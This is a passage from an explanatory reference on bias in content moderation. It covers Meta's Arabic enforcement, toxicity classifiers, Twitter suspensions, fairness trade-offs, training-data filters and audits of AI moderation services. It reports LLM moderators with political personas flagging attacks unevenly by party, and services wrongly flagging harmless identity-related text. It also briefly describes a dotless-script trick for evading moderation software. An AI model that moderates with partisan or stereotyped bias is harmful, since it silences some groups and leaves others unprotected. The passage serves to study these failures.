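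The meaning of the percentage is also unclear. It is probably the share of posts flagged as terrorist content that were inoffensive. It cannot be the false positive rate for all Arabic posts, because Facebook would then have flagged 770,000 of every million acceptable posts. If Facebook flagged 1,000 posts in a collection with a million acceptable ones, and 770 of those flags were wrong, the false positive rate would be only 0.077%. That would still be a very poor result for the people affected, but it would not mean that Facebook deleted most harmless Arabic posts.

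MPR News also reports that Facebook found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was unfair, so the share of mistakes among all removals was probably lower.

For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen invited Facebook users in May 2021 to submit posts the platform had removed. Most of the submitted posts concerned the Middle East conflict. Ten Arab annotators then compared each of 448 posts with Facebook's rules, and about 60% of the time they judged that a post broke no rule. At least seven of the ten agreed on this for 53% of the posts, and all ten for about 30%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke* (2025).

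Differences of taste probably don't explain the unanimous verdicts. But the percentages do not apply to Arabic removals in general, because users chose which posts to submit, and 93% of those users considered Facebook "highly biased". Only 4% of the submissions came from Palestine. The study suggests that Facebook made many mistakes in Arabic, but it included no Hebrew posts, so it does not show that Facebook made fewer mistakes in Hebrew.

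Some Arabic speakers evaded the moderation software by writing in an old style without the dots that distinguish many letters, which people could read but the software could not. Their posts stayed up, but anyone inciting violence could use the same trick.

### Scores in other languages

Perspective also treated languages differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A website with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged only the English insult. They also cite a study that found Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so German speakers would lose more comments on a website that used one threshold for every language.

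A single Hindi word is weak evidence of Perspective's average performance in Hindi. But the two results show that poor support for a language can hurt both its speakers, when their harmless text gets high scores, and the targets of abuse, who are left unprotected when abusive text gets low scores.

In India, Facebook failed to flag anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group because it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali, according to leaked documents reported by MPR News. Meta says accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training them takes large amounts of text. That excuse is weaker for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

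### When the same words are a real threat

Critics of Meta's formula for "death to" statements must account for people who use the same words because they want someone killed. The Oversight Board gives the example of "marg bar Salman Rushdie", which it says moderators should treat as dangerous because the novelist had been the subject of a religious edict and had recently survived an attempt on his life. The Board would also want "death to" statements about politicians removed quickly during events like the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It concluded that no single rule for the phrase could work everywhere.

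Meta replied that it needs "bright-line" rules because ordinary moderators cannot investigate the background of every post. It accepted that such rules sometimes remove harmless speech. This argument is reasonable when a mistake could contribute to a murder, and the Board agreed that heads of state can be at risk.

Exceptions also threaten neutrality. The Board would allow rhetorical threats against a head of state when, for example, the government represses dissent. The Iranian case was easy by that standard, but in others Meta would have to decide which governments were repressive enough, and those governments' supporters would accuse it of taking sides. Meta told the Board that it had become more reluctant to allow a phrase for everyone after the public criticised it for permitting "death to" statements in an earlier crisis, which the Board identifies as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

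A more neutral exception would cover every head of state. Moderators could allow "death to" slogans against them unless the post also mentioned a weapon, a time or a place, or asked someone to act. Meta would not have to judge any government, and people like Rushdie, who lack a head of state's security, would keep the stricter protection. The exception would still leave up some sincere calls for murder, because a dangerous person might not include those details.

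Fixing the errors in Arabic moderation does not require an exception for any political cause. Making classifiers equally accurate in Arabic and Hebrew, and sending posts to reviewers who understand them, would serve both process neutrality and outcome neutrality. It would be harder for Meta to change its ban on praising Hamas without taking a position on the conflict. BSR found that incitement against both Palestinians and Israelis had circulated on Meta's platforms, so looser enforcement for either side would also do harm.

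### The Oversight Board and language models

A language-model moderator could read the Iranian caption together with the cartoon and the date, both of which Meta's formula told human moderators to ignore. The Oversight Board has taken an interest in this use of AI in 2026. Its co-chairs have asked for test results from different cultures and conflict zones, and the Board has received public comments on language models in moderation.

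One submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), comes from CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism. It cites hateful posts that contain no hateful words, such as an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust that used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A list of banned phrases would miss this video but catch the Iranian cartoon. CyberWell also wants models to apply the rules equally to accounts with large and small followings, which Meta may not have done when it penalised use of the Iranian slogan.

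Giving a model more freedom to interpret context also gives it more opportunity to favour a cause. Researchers could test for this with posts that use the same slogan about leaders of different countries, with and without signs of a real plan. An even-handed moderator's verdict should depend on those signs and not on which leader the post names. To extend the test to other languages, native speakers would have to choose slogans that sound equally threatening in each one, because literal translations can differ in force. "Death to" is more likely to sound like a real threat in English than "marg bar" is in Persian.

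## Unequal suspension of Trump and Biden supporters on Twitter

BSR had no figures for how often Arabic and Hebrew speakers broke Meta's rules, so it could not separate biased enforcement from unequal conduct. Arguments about political bias on American platforms have the same problem. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, asked the public about "technology platform censorship". Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, expected the agency to receive hundreds or even thousands of anecdotes that its staff could not check.

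A study of Twitter suspensions after the 2020 presidential election measured users' conduct as well as who was suspended. It examined misinformation rather than rudeness, so its reasoning applies to civility rules only if someone can measure incivility fairly on both sides.

### Suspensions and the news each side shared

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, then randomly drew 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

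The researchers also looked at the news each user had linked to in the month before the election. They chose 60 websites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the researchers also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats.

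According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, these raters scored the New York Post and the Daily Mail fairly highly, as well as the New York Times, and gave their lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News. By either set of ratings, people who used Trump hashtags shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as people who used Biden hashtags. Trump hashtag users also shared far more of these links when only the Republicans' ratings counted.

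Mosleh and colleagues conclude that the suspensions are not evidence of bias, although their data do not rule it out. They did not know why Twitter had suspended each account, so the suspensions are weak evidence of how it enforced its rules on abuse. The period they studied included the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and some users may have lost their accounts for incitement. The Trump group also had more accounts that looked like bots.

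### Simulating a neutral policy

The researchers simulated a politically neutral policy in which every user had the same 1% chance of suspension for each link they shared to a low-quality site. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* quotes their finding that this policy would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters. The simulation used the politically balanced group's ratings of the sites, and the fact-checkers' ratings gave equivalent results.

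It is tempting to compare this ratio with the real one, 4.4, and blame the difference on bias. But the simulated ratio depends on how harsh the imaginary policy is. If each link carries a 1% risk, the chance of suspension after *n* links is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a Biden supporter shares 10 low-quality links and a Trump supporter shares 40, their chances of suspension are 9.6% and 33.1%, a ratio of 3.5. If they share 100 and 400 links, the chances are 63.4% and 98.2%, and the ratio falls to 1.5, although the Trump supporter still shares four times as many. Raising the risk per link would also reduce the ratio, because a very harsh policy suspends nearly everyone who regularly shares such links. Twitter did not actually apply a fixed risk per link, so the simulation cannot show how unequal its suspensions should have been.

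The simulation does show that a neutral policy can produce a large imbalance. It also implies that if Twitter had enforced a rule against such links and suspended the same share of both groups, that would have suggested leniency towards Trump supporters.

In this reference's terms, the simulated policy has a viewpoint effect caused by unequal conduct. Mosleh and colleagues defend that effect on the grounds that reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate aim. Their defence depends on whether the rule itself is justified. A platform could enforce a ban on links to gun shops with perfect consistency and suspend mostly conservatives, who would still have reason to object.

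### Who decides what counts as misinformation

*Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a submission from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains why many conservatives reject research that finds moderation unbiased. If the people who classify misinformation are biased, studies that use their labels to measure conduct can make a biased moderator look fair.

The balanced ratings answer much of this objection, since Republicans also distrusted the sites that Trump supporters shared. But the raters judged only the 60 sites the researchers gave them, so their ratings could not correct for any dubious left-wing sites missing from the lists of fake and hyper-partisan sites. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so a link to a low-rated site counts against the user even if the story is accurate or the user shared it to mock it.

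Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided both problems by studying individual posts. They used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. X shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the posts flagged as misleading by this standard, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, so their numbers do not explain the difference. However, volunteers choose which posts to examine, so the count omits false posts that nobody examined.

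Facebook's enforcement of its vaccine misinformation rules showed a similar imbalance. Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, which contains the same submission. Misinformation was more common in the sceptical communities, but Facebook also appears to have removed some pro-vaccine content, so unequal conduct and mistaken removals can occur together.

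Another way to account for differences in conduct is to compare posts that are alike in all relevant respects except politics. Macpherson describes a 2020 study of YouTube, where moderators removed more comments under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning ones. When the researchers balanced the two sets of videos for extreme content, misinformation and signs of poor reception, such as a high share of dislikes, they found no significant difference in removals.

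This is good evidence against crude political bias, but balancing for dislikes could hide political influence on moderation. Being disliked doesn't break any rule. If many left-wing viewers disliked right-wing videos and YouTube's system responded to dislikes, the left would have influenced moderation.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

People can disagree about whether enforcement was fair even when they know exactly what every account did. Suppose two political camps have 1,000 accounts each. In camp A, 10% of the accounts break a rule, and in camp B, 20% do. In both camps, a detector catches 80% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, and the platform suspends every flagged account.

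| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly suspended | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly suspended | 45 | 40 |
| Total suspended | 125 | 200 |
| Share of suspensions that are correct (precision) | 64% | 80% |

The detector treats the camps identically, but each has an accurate complaint. Camp B lost 60% more accounts than camp A, while 36% of camp A's suspensions were mistakes, compared with 20% of camp B's. Camp A's share is higher because it has fewer violators to catch and more innocent people to flag by mistake.

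A biased detector could produce the same totals. Suppose only 100 accounts in each camp break the rule, but the detector wrongly flags 120 of camp B's 900 innocent accounts. The platform again suspends 125 accounts in camp A and 200 in camp B, but only 40% of camp B's suspensions are correct. Someone would have to review the suspended accounts to tell the two situations apart.

In the original example, the platform might try to satisfy camp A by raising the precision of suspensions in that camp to 80%. If it still caught 80 of camp A's violators, it could wrongly suspend only 20 accounts there, or 2.2% of the innocent ones. An innocent member of camp B, with a 5% risk, would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly suspended. If the platform kept the 5% rate of wrongful suspension in camp A, even catching all 100 violators would raise precision to only 69%.

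Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If *p* is the share of a group that breaks the rule:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of violators caught

If *p* differs between two groups and the detector makes some mistakes, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ. The platform could give both camps a 5% false positive rate and 64% precision, but only by catching 36% of camp B's violators instead of 80%. Camp A could then fairly object that the platform was lenient towards its opponents.

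Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation in either camp, and likewise for every other score. A camp's average score must then equal *p*. If innocent accounts have an average score of *x* and violators an average of *y*:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *p**y* = *p*

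Now suppose that *x* and *y* are also the same in both camps. With two different values of *p*, the equation has only one solution, *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, meaning the detector never makes a mistake. Any real detector makes mistakes, so it must fail at least one of these kinds of equality when conduct differs between the camps.

Some imbalances are still unacceptable. A detector that suspends 13% of one camp's innocent accounts and 5% of the other's may be worse at classifying the first camp's language, in which case a better detector would help. But an auditor who chooses a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes either camp look mistreated. Platforms and their critics would do better to agree on the measure beforehand.

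### Measuring incivility in both parties

All these calculations assume that someone knows who broke the rule. For misinformation, researchers can at least compare a post with the evidence. Incivility depends more on readers' reactions, which may depend on their politics.

Researchers often use Perspective to measure political incivility, although its makers built it to help moderate online comments. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared its scores with people's judgements of a month of broadcasts from three American news programmes. People saw significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective could not reliably distinguish them. Its scores were especially noisy for speech that people found civil or slightly uncivil, which makes a programme's average score nearly meaningless.

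An inaccurate measure does not necessarily favour one party. If the detector in the example were used to measure conduct rather than enforce a rule, it would flag 12.5% of camp A and 20% of camp B, so B would appear 1.6 times as uncivil as A when the true ratio was 2. When error rates are the same for both groups, a real difference looks smaller, but unequal rates can exaggerate a difference or create one that does not exist. For example, if one party swears and the other sneers politely, a classifier that reacts mainly to swearwords will rate the first as less civil, even if voters find the second more offensive.

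An analysis can also be circular if it measures conduct with the same classifier used to remove posts. If a platform removes every post with a toxicity score above 0.8, then uses the same scores to check whether one party was more toxic, differences in the scores will fully explain the removals, even if the classifier is badly biased. Testing for bias requires a measure of conduct that is independent of the classifier.

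Researchers increasingly use language models to score incivility. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* used GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. The prompt left out the politician's name, party and country, and told the model not to penalise quoting abuse to condemn it. Withholding the party is sensible, but a tweet about abortion or border security often reveals it.

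The scoring instructions also include choices that political parties may disagree about. Derogatory language about immigrants, or about ethnic, religious or sexual groups, must score at least 2, while mild contempt for other targets can score 1. This may be a good way to measure harm, but a party that campaigns against immigration has more occasion to break the stricter standard than one that campaigns against bankers.

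A different definition of incivility might burden the other side. PsyPost's *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* reports on a study that used software to search 2.2 million tweets by members of Congress for anger, outrage and indignation. A party can drive a rise in anger without being angrier overall, and an angry tweet need not insult anyone. Even so, a rule against anger could affect Democrats more, while a rule against contempt for immigrants would probably affect Republicans more. A claim that one party is less civil therefore needs to specify the kind of incivility.

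A party's overall toxicity rate also depends on whom its members talk to. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used Perspective on posts and replies from the 2024 election to ask whether toxicity comes from how partisans talk among themselves or how they treat opponents. Suppose members of both parties are rude in 5% of replies to allies and 20% of replies to opponents. If one party sends half its replies to opponents and the other sends a tenth, their overall rates would be 12.5% and 6.5%. The difference would come entirely from how often each party replies to opponents.

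### Moderators with political personas

Language-model moderators can also apply a rule differently depending on whom a post attacks. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this with six open models. They gave the models 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, and had them answer a 62-question political test in character. For each model, they selected the personas that had produced the most extreme answers and had the model judge, in character, whether texts and memes were hateful.

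On 10,000 general statements, the personas hardly affected the accuracy of the three text models, changing the average by at most 1.3 percentage points. One of the image models did get worse, with accuracy falling from 64% to 57%. Left-wing, socially liberal personas tended to flag more than right-wing, authoritarian ones. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the left-wing personas flagged 36.7% of the statements and the right-wing ones flagged 31.5%.

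The political effect was much clearer on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share that each of two sizes of the same model flagged.

| Group attacked | Smaller model, left persona | Smaller model, right persona | Larger model, left persona | Larger model, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
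| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks, whoever the target was. In the larger model and a third, Qwen2.5-32B, each side flagged more attacks on its own camp. Civelli and colleagues suggest that bigger models may play a partisan role more fully, but they tested too few models to separate the effect of size from other differences.

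A platform that checked only overall accuracy could miss this kind of bias. Suppose an automated moderator catches 60 of 100 attacks on each party. If a new instruction makes it catch 70 attacks on Democrats and 50 on Republicans, it still catches 120 in total. The platform would see the change only if it reported results separately for each party.

Every political post in the experiment was labelled hateful, so the test could not measure false positives, and a persona that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The comparison between left and right personas also does not show which way a model leans without a persona, which political bias tests of chatbots try to measure. No sensible platform would give its moderator an extremist persona, so the results matter more for services that let communities or users customise their own moderator, where a description meant to set the moderator's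 tone could also change whom it protects.

### What conservative, transgender and Black users had removed

In autumn 2020, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a platform had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021). They oversampled conservatives and members of several minorities.

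| Group | Had content removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 26% | 10% |

Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% versus 10%), but the difference in content removals was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, being conservative or transgender was associated with more removals of both content and accounts.

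The question could have produced part of this pattern. People who accept that a removal was fair answer no, so a group whose members dispute more of their removals will appear to have had more of them. Respondents also answered from memory, and Haimson and colleagues could not check their answers against platforms' records.

To find out what explained the similar rates, they analysed written answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or accounts. Some belonged to more than one group.

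| What the platform removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Offensive or allegedly offensive content | 17% | 8% | 13% |
| Content removed as "adult" although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
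| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Many of the conservatives' removals therefore look like correct enforcement, such as the removal of a post about hating LGBT people. Transgender users more often described errors, such as a platform removing educational links about surgery that its rules allowed. Black users described losing posts about racism, as Facebook's users and Lee's neighbours had. Three groups can have similar removal rates for different reasons, and equalising the rates alone would not fix any of the mistakes.

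But the explanation depends on who sorts the removals. Haimson and colleagues say they are all politically liberal. They tried to ignore participants' politics while sorting, but for most posts they had only the participants' own descriptions. The politically balanced ratings in the Twitter study support their finding about misinformation, but no such ratings support their judgements about rudeness.

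In one of Haimson and colleagues' examples, the question-and-answer site Quora removed a conservative's post under its civility guidelines because it called someone an "idiot". In another, Twitter removed a transgender user's post and briefly suspended the account after the user told someone they considered transphobic to "fuck off". The researchers count the first post among removals of offensive or allegedly offensive content, but they treat criticism of transphobic people, including the second post, as a grey area because an insult from a marginalised person has less power behind it.

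A civility rule based only on wording would remove both posts, or the second before the first. Taking power into account may be justified, but it is a decision about what the rule should be, and people who disagree with it will count the two groups' violations differently. A politically mixed group of coders could classify the same descriptions twice, first without knowing who wrote each post and then knowing. Any change in their verdicts would show how much of the measured gap in conduct came from judgements about the speaker.

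## Toxicity filters on the text that trains language models

Moderators apply civility rules to posts, but a language model's developers can apply one before training, to the huge collection of web pages from which the model learns. The developers score each page for toxicity and drop those above a threshold. After training, they may also steer the model away from toxic wording, which researchers call detoxification, and score its output to check that this worked. People whose pages are dropped get no notice and cannot appeal. If the filter drops one group's writing more often, the model has less of that group's language to learn from.

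### What a list of banned words removed

The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, excludes every page that contains a word from a list originally written to block rude autocomplete suggestions in a search engine. The list included the word "sex" as well as slurs.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to exclude pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the excluded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

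Dodge and colleagues also applied Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator. The list had removed 42% of the pages that the estimator classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English.

The 42% figure is less reliable than it appears. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three speakers of African American English check pages from C4 that the estimator had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of it in 45% of the pages with an estimated probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and names of rap artists. The blocklist may therefore have removed many pages about hip-hop that were not written in the dialect. However, Deas and colleagues also searched for 17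 grammatical features, such as the habitual "be", and all were rarer after filtering, so the blocklist probably removed some genuine dialect too.

### Perplexity, and what a detoxified model loses

Researchers measure how poorly a model predicts a text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If every probability is 1/20, perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Some studies report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

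Detoxification is supposed to raise a model's perplexity on abusive text. A rise on harmless text is an unwanted side effect, and if the rise is larger for one group's language, that group gets a worse product. A chatbot will misread that group's questions more often, and people in the group may have to switch to standard English to get a good answer.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2, an early language model, in four ways. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its word choice during generation, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They tested the methods on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

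One steering method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets mentioning minorities. As steering with the other method became stronger, perplexity on African American English rose from about three times to almost 400 times that on white-aligned English.

Perplexity can exaggerate the damage. At that method's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, but the model could still write. Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All four methods made the output less toxic, but its quality fell more when the tweet was in African American English, and every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used for detoxification, in which dialect and mentions of minorities too often appeared with the label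 "toxic".

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used Perspective to score the text in C4, which the word list had already filtered. They then trained three new models, each on the text that scored below a different threshold.

| Pages removed | Share of pages kept | Harmless prompts that led to toxic output at least once in 25 tries | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
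|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxic output, with almost no loss of performance on the least toxic text. The strictest filter discarded more than three quarters of the pages and achieved a modest further reduction.

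Filtering worsened the models' predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been easier to predict than those about European Americans, but their loss rose the most of any ethnic group. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets, although the unfiltered model already predicted the former less well (a perplexity of about 250, compared with 120). Some of this dialect gap may come from swearing, which the filter was meant to make less predictable, so Xu and colleagues' matched, harmless tweets are better evidence of a dialect effect.

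### When the same classifier filters and grades

Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective as their filter partly because it would also score the models' output. They had people rate 300 continuations from each model. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

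When a model writes fewer toxic texts, a larger share of Perspective's flags are mistakes, even if Perspective is as accurate as before, as in the example of the political camp with fewer rule-breakers. A developer who keeps trying to reduce flags will then mostly train the model to avoid harmless text.

The strictest model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts. But people who rated 100 continuations in each dialect found little toxicity in either and no clear difference between them. A developer with only the automatic scores might have responded by filtering more strictly, which would have made the model worse at African American English.

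Hartmann and colleagues describe the general problem as circular evaluation. They found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay life and a developer removes them, the model will seldom write about gay people. The same classifier will then score that model better than one that writes about them normally, so the filter's mistake improves the model's score.

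The detoxification study *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tests, for comparison, a method that removes text the Detoxify classifier scores above 0.25. The study states openly that Detoxify also grades the results, and it calls this the best case for filtering. That is fair as an upper limit, but Detoxify's scores cannot show whether people would find the output less offensive. A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues used one to filter output, but they trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, so it may have shared some of Perspective's mistakes.

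Hartmann and colleagues concede that they have not measured how much harm this circularity does. One small test suggests that toxicity filters may not be the main cause. *SLAyiNG* (2025) compared how well a model predicted queer slang terms with the scores those terms received from the filters used on the model's training text. Prediction was significantly related to scores from the quality filter, which is meant to keep well-written pages, but not to toxicity scores.

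### The case for filtering, and current practice

The best argument for filtering is that abuse in the training text affects how a model behaves. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this with small models and a corpus in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly worsened their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences worsened performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing the toxic ones. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little.

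The effects of filtering are also hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop being polite, but cannot easily teach it what the filter removed from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues this about dangerous knowledge, where the stakes are higher than with rudeness.

One argument against filtering is that a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it. A toxicity classifier built on Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model was somewhat less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model (an F1 of 0.73 against 0.78), which matters if the model will later be used for moderation. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, an abusive forum, to a model's training text. Accuracy on a general knowledge exam was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% when it made up a fifth of the total. But guessing gives 25% on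 that exam, so it could hardly have revealed a loss of ability.

Published filters still rely heavily on Jigsaw's data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an openly licensed corpus, used two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing data for a model's later training, accepts texts that Detoxify scores below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can send the rest to a language model for a second check. Limiting the second check to these texts saves money, but a harmless text that Detoxify wrongly scores at 0.6 is rejected without one.

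For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers removed the 5% of pages with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. German loses only 5% even if the classifier is too harsh on it, so the rule achieves a kind of outcome neutrality between languages. It doesn't protect dialects in this way, because African American English is counted as English. It also removes the same share of pages from a language whose web pages are unusually civil as from one whose pages are abusive.

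Deas and colleagues tested 16 recent filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that the dialect estimator classified with high confidence. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English pages than the white-aligned ones, though the estimator's errors affect this result too. They could not examine the training text of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 because it is not public.

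Some newer methods remove less text. In *Deep Ignorance*, a word list alone removed 9.4% of the documents from the last stage of training. Rechecking those documents with a classifier lowered the figure to 5.0%. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents. They tested this on medical knowledge and found that it removed as much of a model's knowledge as removing whole documents did, with less harm to its other abilities. A similar toxicity filter might skip the slurs in a memoir and keep the rest, but they did not test that.

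*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi model whose developers kept a separate collection of the 498,892 documents they had excluded as toxic, 0.6% of the total. Outsiders can therefore check whose writing the filter removed.

### Filters on what a chatbot writes

Developers also put moderation services between a finished model and its users. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, the audit of five such services, asks whose stories these filters would block. It defines a group's speech suppression as a ratio:

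speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. For services that return scores, the audit instead divides the median score of acceptable texts about the group by the median score of acceptable texts in general.

Four of the seven datasets contain mostly short comments and posts. The other three contain OpenAI's moderation examples and summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers labeled the summaries by age rating, counting a summary as acceptable if its film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. The table gives the worst result for each service.

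| Service and measure | Comments and posts: worst group | Suppression | Summaries and OpenAI examples: worst group | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian | 1.20 | Non-Christian | 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT | 1.58 | Men | 1.22 |
| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian | 3.26 | Women | 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian | 2.19 | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White | 2.33 | Non-Christian | 2.35 |
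| Anthropic (flags) | White | 1.97 | Men | 2.96 |

Moderation services flagged texts about non-Christian religions most consistently and mostly did not flag texts about straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

Perspective's apparent lead is uncertain because the two measures are not comparable. For example, OpenAI's worst result on the second set of texts is 1.88 by scores and 5.05 by flags. The ratios also don't show how often each service was wrong. OpenAI wrongly flagged about 3% of all acceptable texts in that set, so a ratio of 5.05 means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable texts about men. Anthropic's lower ratio of 2.96 corresponds to about 25%.

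Films about men may be more violent, and violence was the most common theme in a sample of wrongly flagged summaries. The audit acknowledges that it cannot attribute the flags to identity alone. Jigsaw's template sentences avoid this problem. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost no template sentences about most groups, but its suppression was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones.

Dialect can affect these filters too. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but 8.0% in Jamaican English. Another filter, OMod, missed more toxic prompts when they were written in dialect.

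### Refusals that change over time

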